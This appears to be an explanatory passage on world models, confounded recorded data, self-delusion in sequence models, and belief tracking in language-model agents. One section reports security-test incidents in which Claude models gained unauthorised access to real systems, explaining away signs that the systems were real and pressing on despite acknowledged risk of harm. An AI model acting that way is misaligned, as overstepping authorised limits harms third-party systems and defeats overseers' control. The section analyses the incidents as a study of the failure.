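MOPO steers its policy away from uncertain places, but an agent that can still collect data can improve its model by visiting them. Plan2Explore, a 2020 agent built on Dreamer, has no task at first. It practises inside its model to reach situations where an ensemble disagrees about the next latent state, then visits them in the real environment and trains the model on the results. When given a task, the agent can learn it largely inside the model. PEARL, an agent described in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), first seeks the states where its ensemble's predictions vary most, then switches to controlling the system.

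Chua and colleagues point out that an explorer should seek epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and ignore chance. If the courier got a bonus for any unpredictable outcome, it could stay in front of the lobby television forever. A bonus for disagreement among its five networks would fade once they had all learned that the next programme is unpredictable.

Disagreement shows where the agent could learn something but not whether the knowledge would be useful. In principle, Bayes-adaptive planning accounts for both. It treats the unknown transition model as part of the hidden state, so the agent's belief covers possible models as well as possible situations. The agent then needs no bonus to explore, just as it needed none to listen in the tiger problem, where the model was known.

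Suppose the courier robot's usual route earns 6 per delivery. A new lift would earn either 10 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability, and one ride would show which. With n deliveries left, the usual route earns 6n. Trying the lift earns an average of 5 on the first delivery and 8 on each later one, because the robot keeps using the lift if it is good and otherwise returns to its usual route. The average total is therefore 5 + 8(n − 1). With one delivery left, the robot should stay on its usual route, since 5 is less than 6. With two left, it should try the lift, which earns an average of 13 instead of 12. With ten left, trying the lift earns an average of 77, compared with 60 for the usual route.

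The answer changes if a bad lift would wreck the robot, giving a reward of −100 and ending its deliveries. With n deliveries remaining, trying the lift is then worth 5n − 50 on average, which is always less than the 6n from the usual route. The usual route is also better if the robot's policy is fixed after training. The robot then can't act on what it learns about the lift, so a policy of taking it earns an average of 5 per delivery, compared with 6 for the usual route.

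An agent should seek uncertainty when it can survive its mistakes, update its model and use the knowledge many times. It should avoid uncertainty when a mistake could be irreversible or when it can't learn from the outcome. Agents can rarely calculate the best choice exactly, because a belief over every possible model of a building is too large to compute, so in practice they use a few sampled models or an ensemble of networks. Neither seeking nor avoiding uncertainty helps when all the networks agree on a false prediction. If they all predict flat floor at the top of a staircase, the robot has no reason to investigate the spot or stay away from it.

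## Why recorded behaviour can mislead a model

A model can predict its training recordings accurately and still lead an agent to choose badly, because the people in the recordings may have acted on information the model lacks. Training an ensemble on the same recordings does not reveal this problem.

### The icy road

Suppose half of all roads are icy. Drivers can feel the ice, and they brake early on 90% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. A record of 2,000 drives might look like this:

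| | Braked early | Of these, skidded | Did not brake early | Of these, skidded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy road | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Dry road | 100 | 0 (0%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All roads | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) |

Early braking makes a skid less likely on both surfaces. But if the model's camera can't detect ice, the model learns only the combined rates in the bottom row. It predicts skids in 18% of cases after early braking and 10.5% otherwise, so its predictions favour not braking early.

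Both figures are correct for the recorded drivers. Early braking goes with skidding because 90% of it took place on ice. An agent that can't detect ice is in a different position, since half of its roads will be icy whatever it decides. Its chances of skidding are:

- if it brakes early: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%
- if it doesn't: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%

An agent that followed the model's advice would skid more than three times as often as one that did the opposite.

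An intervention sets an action independently of whatever would normally determine it. In the usual notation, P(skid | brake) is the chance of a skid when a recorded driver braked, here 18%, and P(skid | do(brake)) is the chance when the agent brakes by intervention, here 10%. The ice is a hidden confounder, meaning it influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the model's data.

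Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, describe the same mismatch in latent world models. A planner has to compare what would happen under different actions, but the model is trained only to predict what happened next in the log. A low prediction error on the log therefore doesn't show that the model can correctly predict the effects of those actions.

More recordings of the same kind don't help either. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this with two environments that produce identical records. Suppose a light comes on half the time, and a demonstrator presses a button whenever it does. A bell rings exactly when the demonstrator presses the button. In one environment the button rings the bell, and in the other the light does. If the record omits the light, nothing in it distinguishes the two environments. Yet an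 agent that presses the button without seeing the light will hear the bell every time in the first environment and half the time in the second.

### A model deceived by its own actions

A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a record of actions and observations, and it can act by carrying out the actions it predicts. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that such a model can then treat its own actions as evidence about the world, an error they call self-delusion. They distinguish this from ordinary confounding in recorded data, although in the icy-road example both errors depend on the ice.

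With no evidence about the road, the sequence model predicts a 50% chance that a driver will brake early, so it brakes early with the same probability. Suppose it does. In its training data, 90% of early braking took place on ice, so it now assigns a 90% probability to ice. But it braked without any information about the road, so the true chance is still 50%.

The mistake affects later decisions. Suppose the road has a second bend, where the recorded drivers decide again, with the same percentages. A model that braked at the first bend will brake at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it did not brake at the first bend, it assigns a 90% probability to the road being dry and will brake at the second with probability 0.18. The model therefore tends to repeat an arbitrary first choice.

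The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, while still treating observations as evidence. In Bayes' rule, this means leaving out the probability that a recorded driver would have chosen the action. If the model brakes early and the car doesn't skid, only the lack of a skid counts as evidence.

| | Weight for ice | Weight for dry road | Chance of ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own action treated as evidence | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 | 88% |
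| Own action treated as an intervention | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 44% |

The corrected model uses the effect of braking as evidence about the road, but not the decision to brake. If the car doesn't skid, the road is slightly more likely to be dry. The Bayes filter already works this way, because its update leaves out the probability of choosing the action.

Ortega and colleagues tested the remedy on a simulated slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knew which arm was best and chose it 60% of the time. Suppose a model tries arm 3 first and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as evidence, it still assigns arm 3 the highest probability of being best, 33%. If it treats the choice as an intervention, that probability falls from 20% to 8%. In the three sample runs shown for each method, the model that treated its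 choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs, while the model that treated them as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three.

Ortega and colleagues train a network to behave like the corrected model by letting it choose its own action and then asking an expert, who knows the hidden facts, what they would have done. The loss penalises the network for giving the expert's choice a low probability. The network's own action goes into its history and carries no information about the ice, so the network learns not to treat that action as evidence.

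Letting the network choose its own actions during training requires an expert who can respond to them. With a fixed set of demonstrations, the network may choose an action that differs from the recorded one, and the recording can't show what would have followed. Switching to another recording that contains the chosen action doesn't help, because the conditions may differ. In a driving task, for example, the other recording may have been made on a different surface. Ortega and colleagues described learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem.

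### Imitating the wrong cue

An imitator can also mistake the cause of a demonstrated action even when it can observe the real one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian ahead. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start braking, and it would drive better if the dashboard were covered.

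A policy that repeats the driver's previous action can look excellent on recordings. If the driver switches between braking and not braking in one frame out of 50, the policy is right 98% of the time. Its errors all fall in the most important frames, where the driver starts or stops braking.

de Haan and colleagues gave imitators the expert's previous action as an extra input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, this made the imitator better at predicting the expert on held-out recordings and worse at playing the game. They also cite results from a realistic driving game, where an imitator that received the car's past positions predicted recordings better than one that didn't. Yet it drove only about half as far (145 compared with 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

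These results pose a problem for agents with a partial view, which need their history to track what they can't see. Ignoring the past would stop an imitator from copying its last action, but would also stop it from estimating a puck's velocity. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment and favoured those that earned more reward. On a simulated car and a hopping robot, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Asking an expert about situations where the candidate policies disagreed also helped in those two tasks, but not in the Atari games.

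If developers already know which cue is misleading, they may not need new trials. For example, the method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action and learns entirely from recordings. But the misleading cue isn't always obvious. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which fails if somebody moves the bowl.

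### When an agent's own experience misleads it

An agent's own experience can be confounded. According to *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020), any information that the policy used to choose an action but the model doesn't receive acts as a confounder. Compressed models run this risk because they deliberately leave information out.

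In one example, an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The agent has learned to hug only teddies. Suppose it trains a model to predict reward from a sequence of actions, without observing which bear it met. In the agent's experience, visiting the forest and then hugging nearly always earned 1, so the model predicts a reward of about 1 for that sequence. But an agent that committed to hugging before it saw the bear would earn only 0.25 on average.

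If staying at home earns 0.6, the agent should stay at home, because even going to the forest and hugging only teddies earns 0.5 on average. An agent that plans with the model goes to the forest instead. The better the policy that collected the data, the more the model overestimates the reward for going to the forest and hugging, because a good policy hugs only when hugging is rewarded.

### Driving logs and passive video

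*AnyGoal* (2026) explains that a model trained only on recorded expert behaviour can learn to ignore the action it receives. If the expert always does the same thing in a given situation, the situation alone is enough to predict what comes next. The model then predicts the expert's behaviour whatever action a planner proposes.

Driving logs also contain almost no crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam scenes that all ended in a collision. Each model received the current frame and the path the car actually took. Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. Most often, they avoided the collision by making the car depart from the given path, for example by slowing down. A careful driver would have done the same, but the planner needs a prediction of what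 happens if the car follows the given path.

The researchers trained a new model on ordinary driving and thousands of accident videos, with extra weight on other road users. It generated the collision in 86% of the test scenes. Some of this advantage may come from familiarity, since those scenes and the training accidents came from the same dataset. But it generated a crash for only 8% of the collision-free clips from that dataset, so it hadn't simply learned to associate that kind of footage with accidents.

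The new model also led to better choices. In six trials, the researchers moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a van and used each model to choose between braking and continuing. Once the dummy had started to cross, the choice was to brake at every decision point with the new model and at 30% of them with Vista. Before the crossing, the choice with Vista was always to continue, which was correct, while the new model led to unnecessary braking 10% of the time. The main fault in the driving logs was that outcomes were missing, rather than that a confounder was hidden, but the effect was similar because the model made a dangerous action look safe.

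Passive video doesn't include a record of the actions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that developers who use human video have to infer each action from the images, and that the video doesn't contain everything the person knew. For example, a cook may reach for a cloth because a pan feels hot, but the camera doesn't record heat.

A network can infer actions by compressing the change between two frames into a short code, called a latent action, from which a second network must predict the later frame. If only the agent moves, the code tends to represent its action. But *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified linear model, that the code also encodes changes the agent didn't cause, such as movement in the background. Adding action labels counteracts this. *Latent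 Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) notes that when background changes are correlated with actions, learning from video alone can take exponentially more data than learning from recordings with action labels.

### Data that repair the fault

The most direct fix is to record what the demonstrators knew. If the log includes the road surface, a model can learn the skid rate for each action on each surface, then average the rates for each action, weighting each surface by how common it is. This method, called backdoor adjustment, gives the correct skid rates of 10% and 32.5%. It works only if the log contains both actions on both surfaces. If every driver had braked early on ice, the log would have no data on what happens when a driver on ice doesn't brake early.

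Randomising the action can show which action is safer even if nobody records whether the road was icy. If a coin toss decides whether the driver brakes early, about half the drives in each group will be on ice, so the raw skid rates will be about 10% with early braking and 32.5% without it. Fifty drives of each kind would produce about 5 and 16 skids, which is usually enough to show the difference. A million ordinary recordings would still give the wrong answer. The drawback of randomising is that some drivers have to drive on ice without braking early.

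Rezende and colleagues reduce the amount of randomness needed by recording the action that the policy intended before chance occasionally overrode it. On the icy road, suppose the car sometimes ignores the driver and does the opposite. The skid rates would be:

| | Car brakes early | Car doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Driver intended to brake early | 18% | 54.5% |
| Driver did not intend to | 2% | 10.5% |
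| Average over both intentions | 10% | 32.5% |

The driver's intention contains enough information about the ice to correct the comparison, even though the log doesn't record the ice. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or right, one model used the policy's action probabilities to make a similar correction. It generated food in about half its rollouts, which is the correct rate, while the uncorrected model generated food too often.

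An agent's own trials also correct a model misled by recorded behaviour, if the agent's choices don't depend on information the model lacks. The trials include the results of actions that experts avoid. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) identifies the lack of such results as a gap in demonstrations for language agents.

A simulator allows an even cleaner comparison. Resani and Shi save its complete state, run it from that state once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing), and train the model to predict the difference. In one test, this reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% relative to a model trained on the same runs without comparing them. Training this way from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not. Nobody can restore a real road to exactly the same state, so the method depends on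 how good the simulator is.

### What would have happened otherwise

Even a model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions may be unable to tell whether a different action would have prevented a particular accident. Suppose an agent doesn't brake early on an icy road, and skids. On ice, 60% of drives skid without early braking and 20% skid with it. If every drive that would skid with early braking would also skid without it, a third of the skids without early braking would have happened anyway. If no drive would skid in both cases, early braking would have prevented all of them. It's impossible to tell from logs which is true, because each drive shows the result of only one action.

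This is a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened after a different action under the same hidden conditions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found that direct predictions from two driving models did not match the true answers in a simulator. Such predictions use only the history before the action, so they miss the evidence about the hidden conditions in what happened afterwards.

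*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) offers a shortcut for estimating what a different action would have done in some physical systems. It takes the real outcome and adds the difference that the model predicts between the two actions. If an unseen current pushed a boat two metres off course, the estimate for another heading includes the same two metres. In four simulators, this raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method assumes that, over a short time, the hidden disturbance adds its own push, as a current does. It can fail when the disturbance changes how strongly the action works, as in the paper's example of braking on ice.

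### When no repair is needed

The ordinary figures are correct if the agent only needs to predict what other people will experience. When a human driver ahead brakes early, the chance of ice is 90%, and that driver's chance of skidding is 18%.

Recordings are also enough for planning if the model receives everything that influenced both the recorded choice and its outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* contrasts an autopilot that steers using only the camera images the model receives with a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. The autopilot's log is safe to learn from even though the current is hidden, because the current affected the autopilot's choices only through what the camera recorded. The skipper's log is unsafe because the skipper responded directly to a current that the model can't observe and that also moved the boat. *WhatIf* (2026) proves the corresponding result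 for robots. When the model receives all the shared influences, the next state has the same probability whether the model reads the action from a log or the agent takes it, for any action that the log covers.

According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, many tabletop robots meet the condition because their logs contain everything the controller used. DreamerV3 should largely meet it too when it learns from its own play, since its policy acts on the model's latent state. Dreamer 4's recordings of human players are less certain to meet it, because a player may act on something they saw minutes earlier, outside the model's 9.6-second window.

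Coverage is a separate requirement. An autopilot that never turns hard leaves no evidence about hard turns, even if its log is otherwise complete.

Ortega and colleagues add that self-delusion has little effect when observations soon reveal the hidden facts. If the road surface were visible, the model would have no reason to infer ice from its own braking.

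## World models in language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text, and a program carries out some of what the agent writes as commands. The agent may type into a terminal, call a tool such as a calendar, or press buttons on a screen. Much of the environment's state is hidden from it, including the contents of files it hasn't opened and what the person who set the task really wants.

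The agent may not know whether its last step worked. Suppose it presses "pay" on a booking site and the page times out. The payment may have gone through, so pressing the button again could pay twice. Checking the order history first gives the agent information before it commits to an action, as listening does in the tiger problem.

Some actions change the state without any visible sign. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting the file report.txt. The terminal may print nothing informative, but an attempt to read the file many steps later will produce an error. The agent has to infer the change when it happens and remember it.

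### Implicit and explicit models

A language model has learned from its training text what usually follows a command, and its context contains a transcript of the current task. Together these can act as an implicit world model. An explicit world model is a separate component with its own record of the environment's state, which the agent can query and a developer can inspect.

The transcript leaves nothing out, so in principle the agent needs no other record, but it has to work out the present state from the raw text at every step. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two transcripts can imply the same belief and still lead a language model to different actions, because their wording or order differs. In the tiger problem, for example, "left, left, right" and a single "left" are different texts that should lead to the same choice.

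Giving agents an explicit simulator doesn't always help. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the results of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), in which agents had access to a perfect simulator. The agents often didn't consult it when it would have helped, or misused its answers, and some did worse when they had to use it.

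### Asking what is known now

Kumar and colleagues think simulation is a poor way to find out about the present. Suppose a self-driving car is about to change lanes, and there is a 5% chance that another car is in its blind spot. If it simulates the lane change five times, there is a 77% chance that all five simulations will be safe. A simulated crash might also have another cause, such as a car ahead braking, so the agent couldn't conclude from it that it should check the blind spot. The agent can therefore query their belief-based world model about both what would happen after an action and what is known about the current state.

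The researchers tested this in three text games. In one of them, ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks with objects hidden around a home. They wrote the belief tracker by hand. It starts by giving equal probability to every place where the game can put an object. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, the tracker sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. This is a Bayes filter that assumes the object never moves and the agent always finds it when searching the right place.

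In one task, the agent had to heat an egg and put it in the bin, in a kitchen with 25 places to search. Without the tracker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the fridge, worktops, shelves, cupboards, drawers and stove, and ran out of its 30 steps. With the tracker, it queried the tracker for the egg's location and got seven places, each with a probability of 0.14. After it found no egg in five of them, the tracker gave 0.50 each to the sink and the bin. The egg was already in the bin, and the agent finished the task in 20 steps.

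Kumar and colleagues also tried two smaller language models, and gave each model a tool that checked whether a proposed action was possible. The tracker and the checker together improved on the plain agent in every case, and usually did better than either alone. The checker is a very limited simulator, so the results don't show how belief queries compare with full simulation. The measured savings also leave out the extra computing time for queries, which didn't count as steps.

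The egg example shows another difficulty in interpreting these results. The tracker contained the rule that this game never puts eggs in drawers or cupboards, which cut the search from 25 places to seven before the agent had looked anywhere. The agent without the tracker didn't have this information. Kumar and colleagues compared the tracker with one that recorded only what the agent had observed, and the full tracker did better. But the simpler tracker lacked both the placement rules and the probabilities, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

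A second experiment tested the effect of the probabilities alone. The researchers changed the game so that the object was more likely to be in some places than others. One tracker reported the probabilities, while another listed the same places in random order without them. Agents eventually succeeded about as often with either tracker, but they succeeded sooner with the probabilities. Under the distribution the researchers used, the most likely of seven places would contain the object 46% of the time. Searching from most to least likely would take 2.4 looks on average, compared with 4 in random order.

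### Giving the model only the belief

In Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine, a Bayes filter outside the language model updates the probabilities of the environment's possible states. The language model receives only these probabilities and not the transcript, so it can't react to the wording or order of past events. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combined agent's value exactly equals the value of its rule for choosing actions from beliefs, measured in the version of the problem whose states are beliefs, but they don't prove that the rule is a good one.

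They tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 40 one-shot tiger games in which the agent gets one free sound at the start.

| What the model receives | Success | Average extra listens | Average discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest sound | 80% | 0 | −12.0 |
| Its own written summary of its belief | 80% | 0 | −12.0 |
| Exact probabilities | 95% | 1.45 | 3.1 |

The first two agents opened a door immediately in every game. Writing a summary did not change the model's behaviour, but the exact probabilities led it to wait.

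The agent still opened a door slightly too early. The design calls for a prompt that tells the model to maximise its expected immediate reward. Under that rule, the agent should open a door once the probability that it is safe passes 0.9, which takes a lead of two sounds. Following the rule exactly would give 97% success and about 1.7 extra listens, close to what the agent did. The best rule is to wait for a lead of three. The filter supplied the right belief, but the agent also needed to plan more than one step ahead.

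These experiments are small. In a separate run of 25 games, the same design succeeded 84% of the time. A harder task used six simulated computers, each either vulnerable or secure, which gave 64 possible states. On that task, the three agents showed no clear difference in reward. The researchers also planned to test a model that reads the full transcript, but lacked the budget. The results therefore show that exact probabilities beat a single observation or a poor summary in the tiger game, but not that they beat the full transcript, which most language-model agents use.

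### World models written as programs

In both of these designs, people have to write the transition and observation models. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, get a language model to write them as program code. Their method, Pinductor, works as follows:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, ten recorded attempts, and a list of the parts that a state can have, such as a grid, the agent's position and the object it is carrying. It writes programs for the starting state, the effects of actions, the observations and the rewards.
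2. A particle filter runs these programs on the recordings. It compares what the agent would have observed in each guessed state with what it really observed.
3. The language model receives a score, examples of wrong predictions, and cases where its drafts disagree about what happens next. It then revises the code.
4. A planner uses one of the best drafts to act. The new recordings go into the data, and the revision continues.

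The filter in step 2 gives each guess a weight of e^(−d/κ), where d measures how far the predicted observation is from the real one and κ sets how strict the comparison is. If κ is 1, a guess that predicts the observation perfectly gets a weight of 1, and one that is wrong only about the carried object (d = 1) gets e⁻¹, or 0.37. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. A filter that required an exact match would delete the second guess, even though the mismatch might come only from a small mistake in the observation program.

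Six and colleagues used the language model Qwen 3.6 Plus. After three practice episodes, their agent won 83% of the time in a grid world with lava and 80% in one with four rooms. With a single draft of the code, it won 8% and 5% of the time, so most of the success came from checking and revising the code. On most tasks the agent did about as well as DreamerV3, which started from the same demonstrations and practised for 1,000 episodes.

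Earlier systems that write world models as code, such as WorldCoder, mostly assume that the agent can see the whole state. Another, POMDP Coder, receives the true hidden states after each episode. Pinductor won 67% of easy Minesweeper games, the same as POMDP Coder, without ever receiving the mine locations. In a block-stacking task, its success rate was 60%, compared with 100% for POMDP Coder. Part of that gap arose because the recordings didn't establish what the gripper does when it reaches the end of the row, so the language model had to guess. Given the same request 50 times, it wrote a fully correct model 36% of the time.

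A world model written as code takes little computing to run, and a person can read it, including the line that removes report.txt from the list of files. But somebody still has to list the parts of the state. The method also did poorly in early tests on a pole balanced on a cart, where the state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds.

### Simulating a computer with a language model

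Researchers can train a language model to imitate an environment, such as the whole web, that no short program could predict. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two such models, trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. They cover seven kinds of environment: terminals, software projects, web search, tools that agents call through a standard interface, Android phones, websites and desktop computers.

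At each step, the model receives a description of the starting state, the transcript so far and the agent's latest action. It then writes what the environment would return. For screens, it writes a structured text description of the page instead of an image. Training began with recorded interactions, continued with examples in which the model reasons before it predicts, and ended with reinforcement learning, in which a grading model and fixed checks scored the predictions.

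On a test of 2,170 predictions, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Comparing each model with itself before this training is more informative. The larger model rose from 54.7 to 58.7, and the smaller one from 47.7 to 56.4. Search was the hardest environment, where no model scored above 38. A transcript can show which files a terminal command should have changed, but it doesn't contain the current results of a web search.

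A simulator of this kind needs information about the hidden state, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* identifies this need as the main bottleneck. In one experiment, the team trained agents in simulated applications and tested them in real ones. When the simulator had no detailed instructions, the agents' success rate on one test fell slightly, from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the instructions specified how the simulator should respond at each step, including errors and missing results, the success rate rose to 36.1%.

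In one study, a language-model agent trained in 1,000 fictional worlds, each with its own database, so it had to search because it couldn't answer from memory. Its score on a real web-search test rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulated search results deliberately left out details, which taught the agent to look for them by opening more pages. It went from 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the agent trained with live search dropped to 1.5.

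Predicting the environment can also be part of an agent's own training. In one study, a language model was trained only to predict what environments return, then tested as an agent. Its success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and it improved on all six other tests. When it wrote down a prediction before acting, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. This training strengthens a world model that is implicit in the agent, which has no separate component to query. However, the study didn't include a comparison with a model given the same amount of other training, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at reasoning.

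### Success that exists only in the simulation

A simulator can get a single step wrong and stay consistent afterwards. Long and colleagues tested for this by letting an agent act in a simulated game, then repeating its actions in the real game. They compared an ordinary prompted language model with their system, Trace2Env, which looks up rules and examples from old recordings and keeps a separate record of the current state.

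| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when repeated in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| ScienceWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| ScienceWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In one ALFWorld task, the agent tried to put down a box of tissues with a "put" command, which the game didn't support. The prompted model wrongly predicted that the box was in place, and the agent ended the task without completing it. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen and kept the box in the agent's inventory. The agent then asked for help, found the valid command and used it. Most ALFWorld tasks involve putting an object somewhere, so this mistake may account for much of the 3%.

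In Trace2Env, anything the record doesn't list is unknown, not absent. If no step has revealed whether a folder contains report.txt, the simulator shouldn't treat the file as missing. The record doesn't assign probabilities to the possibilities, so it is not a full belief state.

### Other people's beliefs

When an agent works with people, their beliefs are part of the environment's state, because they affect what people do next. Suppose a meeting has moved from three o'clock to four, and Ana hasn't read the message about it. An assistant that tracks only the calendar will predict that she arrives at four. To predict that she will arrive at three, it also has to track when Ana thinks the meeting starts. It can then work out that phoning her would be useful, because the call would correct her belief even though it wouldn't change the calendar.

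*Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a "mental world model" for predicting a person's behavior. The model divides the person's history into events. For each event, it estimates how the person interpreted what happened and updates a set of mental factors. It carries earlier mental states forward, on the assumption that they tend to persist, and uses the result to predict what the person will do in the final event. Developers can inspect the intermediate estimates, which makes the prediction easier to follow, but a correct prediction doesn't prove that the estimates match what the person thought.

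*CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models on simulated societies and finds that a model can be good at one task and poor at another. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but scored below chance at inferring traits. It also did worse than OpenAI's Sol at inferring beliefs and at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. Nearly all the models estimated the size of an intervention's effect so badly that assuming no effect would have been more accurate. A model's usefulness to an agent depended more on how well it inferred beliefs and predicted the effects of interventions than on how well it forecast quantities. This fits the earlier finding that a model can predict recordings well and still mispredict the effects of actions.

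### When evidence doesn't change the belief

An agent can have strong evidence about a hidden fact and fail to use it. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret signs that the systems were real.

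Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that its surroundings are real, which is odds of 1 to 99. It then observes three independent signs, each five times as likely if the surroundings are real as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, each sign multiplies the odds by five. The odds rise to 5 to 99, then 25 to 99, then 125 to 99, which are probabilities of about 5%, 20% and 56%. A model that explains away each sign as it appears, treating it as equally likely either way, stays at 1%.

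One of the models tested whether the internet was real and decided that the model itself was in a full replica. A perfect replica would produce all the same signs as the real internet, so no sign could favour either over the other. Suppose the starting probabilities were 0.1% for the replica, 1% for the real internet and 98.9% for an ordinary simulation. After the three signs, they would be 5%, 53% and 42%, and the real internet would still be ten times as likely as the replica.

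In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view and judged the models' reasoning biased, meaning they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing. It also judged the models reckless, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

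Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model single pieces of the evidence without the preceding transcript, they were much more likely to judge the system real, so the model could recognize the evidence. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief may therefore not explain its actions.

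Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

A careful agent would update its belief correctly and also weigh the consequences of acting on it. If finishing the exercise is worth 1 and harming a real system is worth −100, acting is worthwhile only when the probability that the system is real is below 1/101, or just under 1%. On those figures, the model should have stopped to check before it saw any sign that the system was real.

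An explicit belief tracker might not have prevented the incidents. A Bayes filter would have done the multiplication correctly, but it needs estimates of how much more likely each sign is in the real world. If the same language model supplies those estimates, they can carry its bias. A tracker also wouldn't help if the agent behaves the same way whether the probability is 5% or 50%.

### Does a strong model need an explicit belief?

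Kumar and colleagues found that the belief tracker helps more when the task is harder for the model. Sonnet 4.6 could already do nearly all the tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and the tracker saved it only a few steps. It helped much more in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent has a narrow view and has to choose every turn and step. The action checker made little difference in BabyAI, probably because Sonnet rarely tries impossible actions. A stronger model might need less help in BabyAI too, but more in a harder game.

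Long and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to predict the next observation in seven environments, from terminals to an online shop. Their results help distinguish keeping track of the state from knowing how the environment works.

| What the model has | Average score |
|---|---|
| The transcript | 69.5 |
| The transcript and a separate record of the state | 70.8 |
| The transcript and knowledge from old recordings | 74.4 |
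| All three | 75.9 |

The separate record added only about one point, while the knowledge added nearly five. This suggests that a strong model can work out much of the current state from a transcript, at least when the transcript comes from a real environment and the model has to predict only one step. In the egg search, too, much of the benefit probably came from the rules for where the game can put eggs. Putting those rules in the prompt of an agent without a tracker would test this. If that agent did as well as the one with the tracker, the tracker's probabilities would be repeating what the model could work out for itself.

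There is some evidence that a transcript alone is not always enough for a language model to act well. In Six and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 3.6 Plus rarely succeeded in the lava, four-room and locked-door worlds when it acted directly from the history. It did far better when it wrote a program and left the tracking and planning to other software. The two setups differ in the planner as well as the belief, so the comparison doesn't show how much the belief contributed.

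A recorded belief can be useful even if it repeats what the model already tracks, because other software can act on it. The booking agent's record could list the payment as "unknown", and a simple rule could block a second payment until the agent had checked the order history. A developer can't attach that rule to a belief that exists only in the network's activations without a reliable way to read it.

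## Testing whether a trained network holds a world model

A network that nobody built as a world model may still contain one. Three criteria help to decide:

- Reading: a researcher can recover the environment's state from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally.
- Changing: if the researcher edits the activations to represent a different state, the network behaves as that state requires.
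- Consistency: the network behaves the same way after any two histories that lead to the same state.

The usual tool for reading is a probe, a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict the state from the activations.

### Why one criterion is not enough

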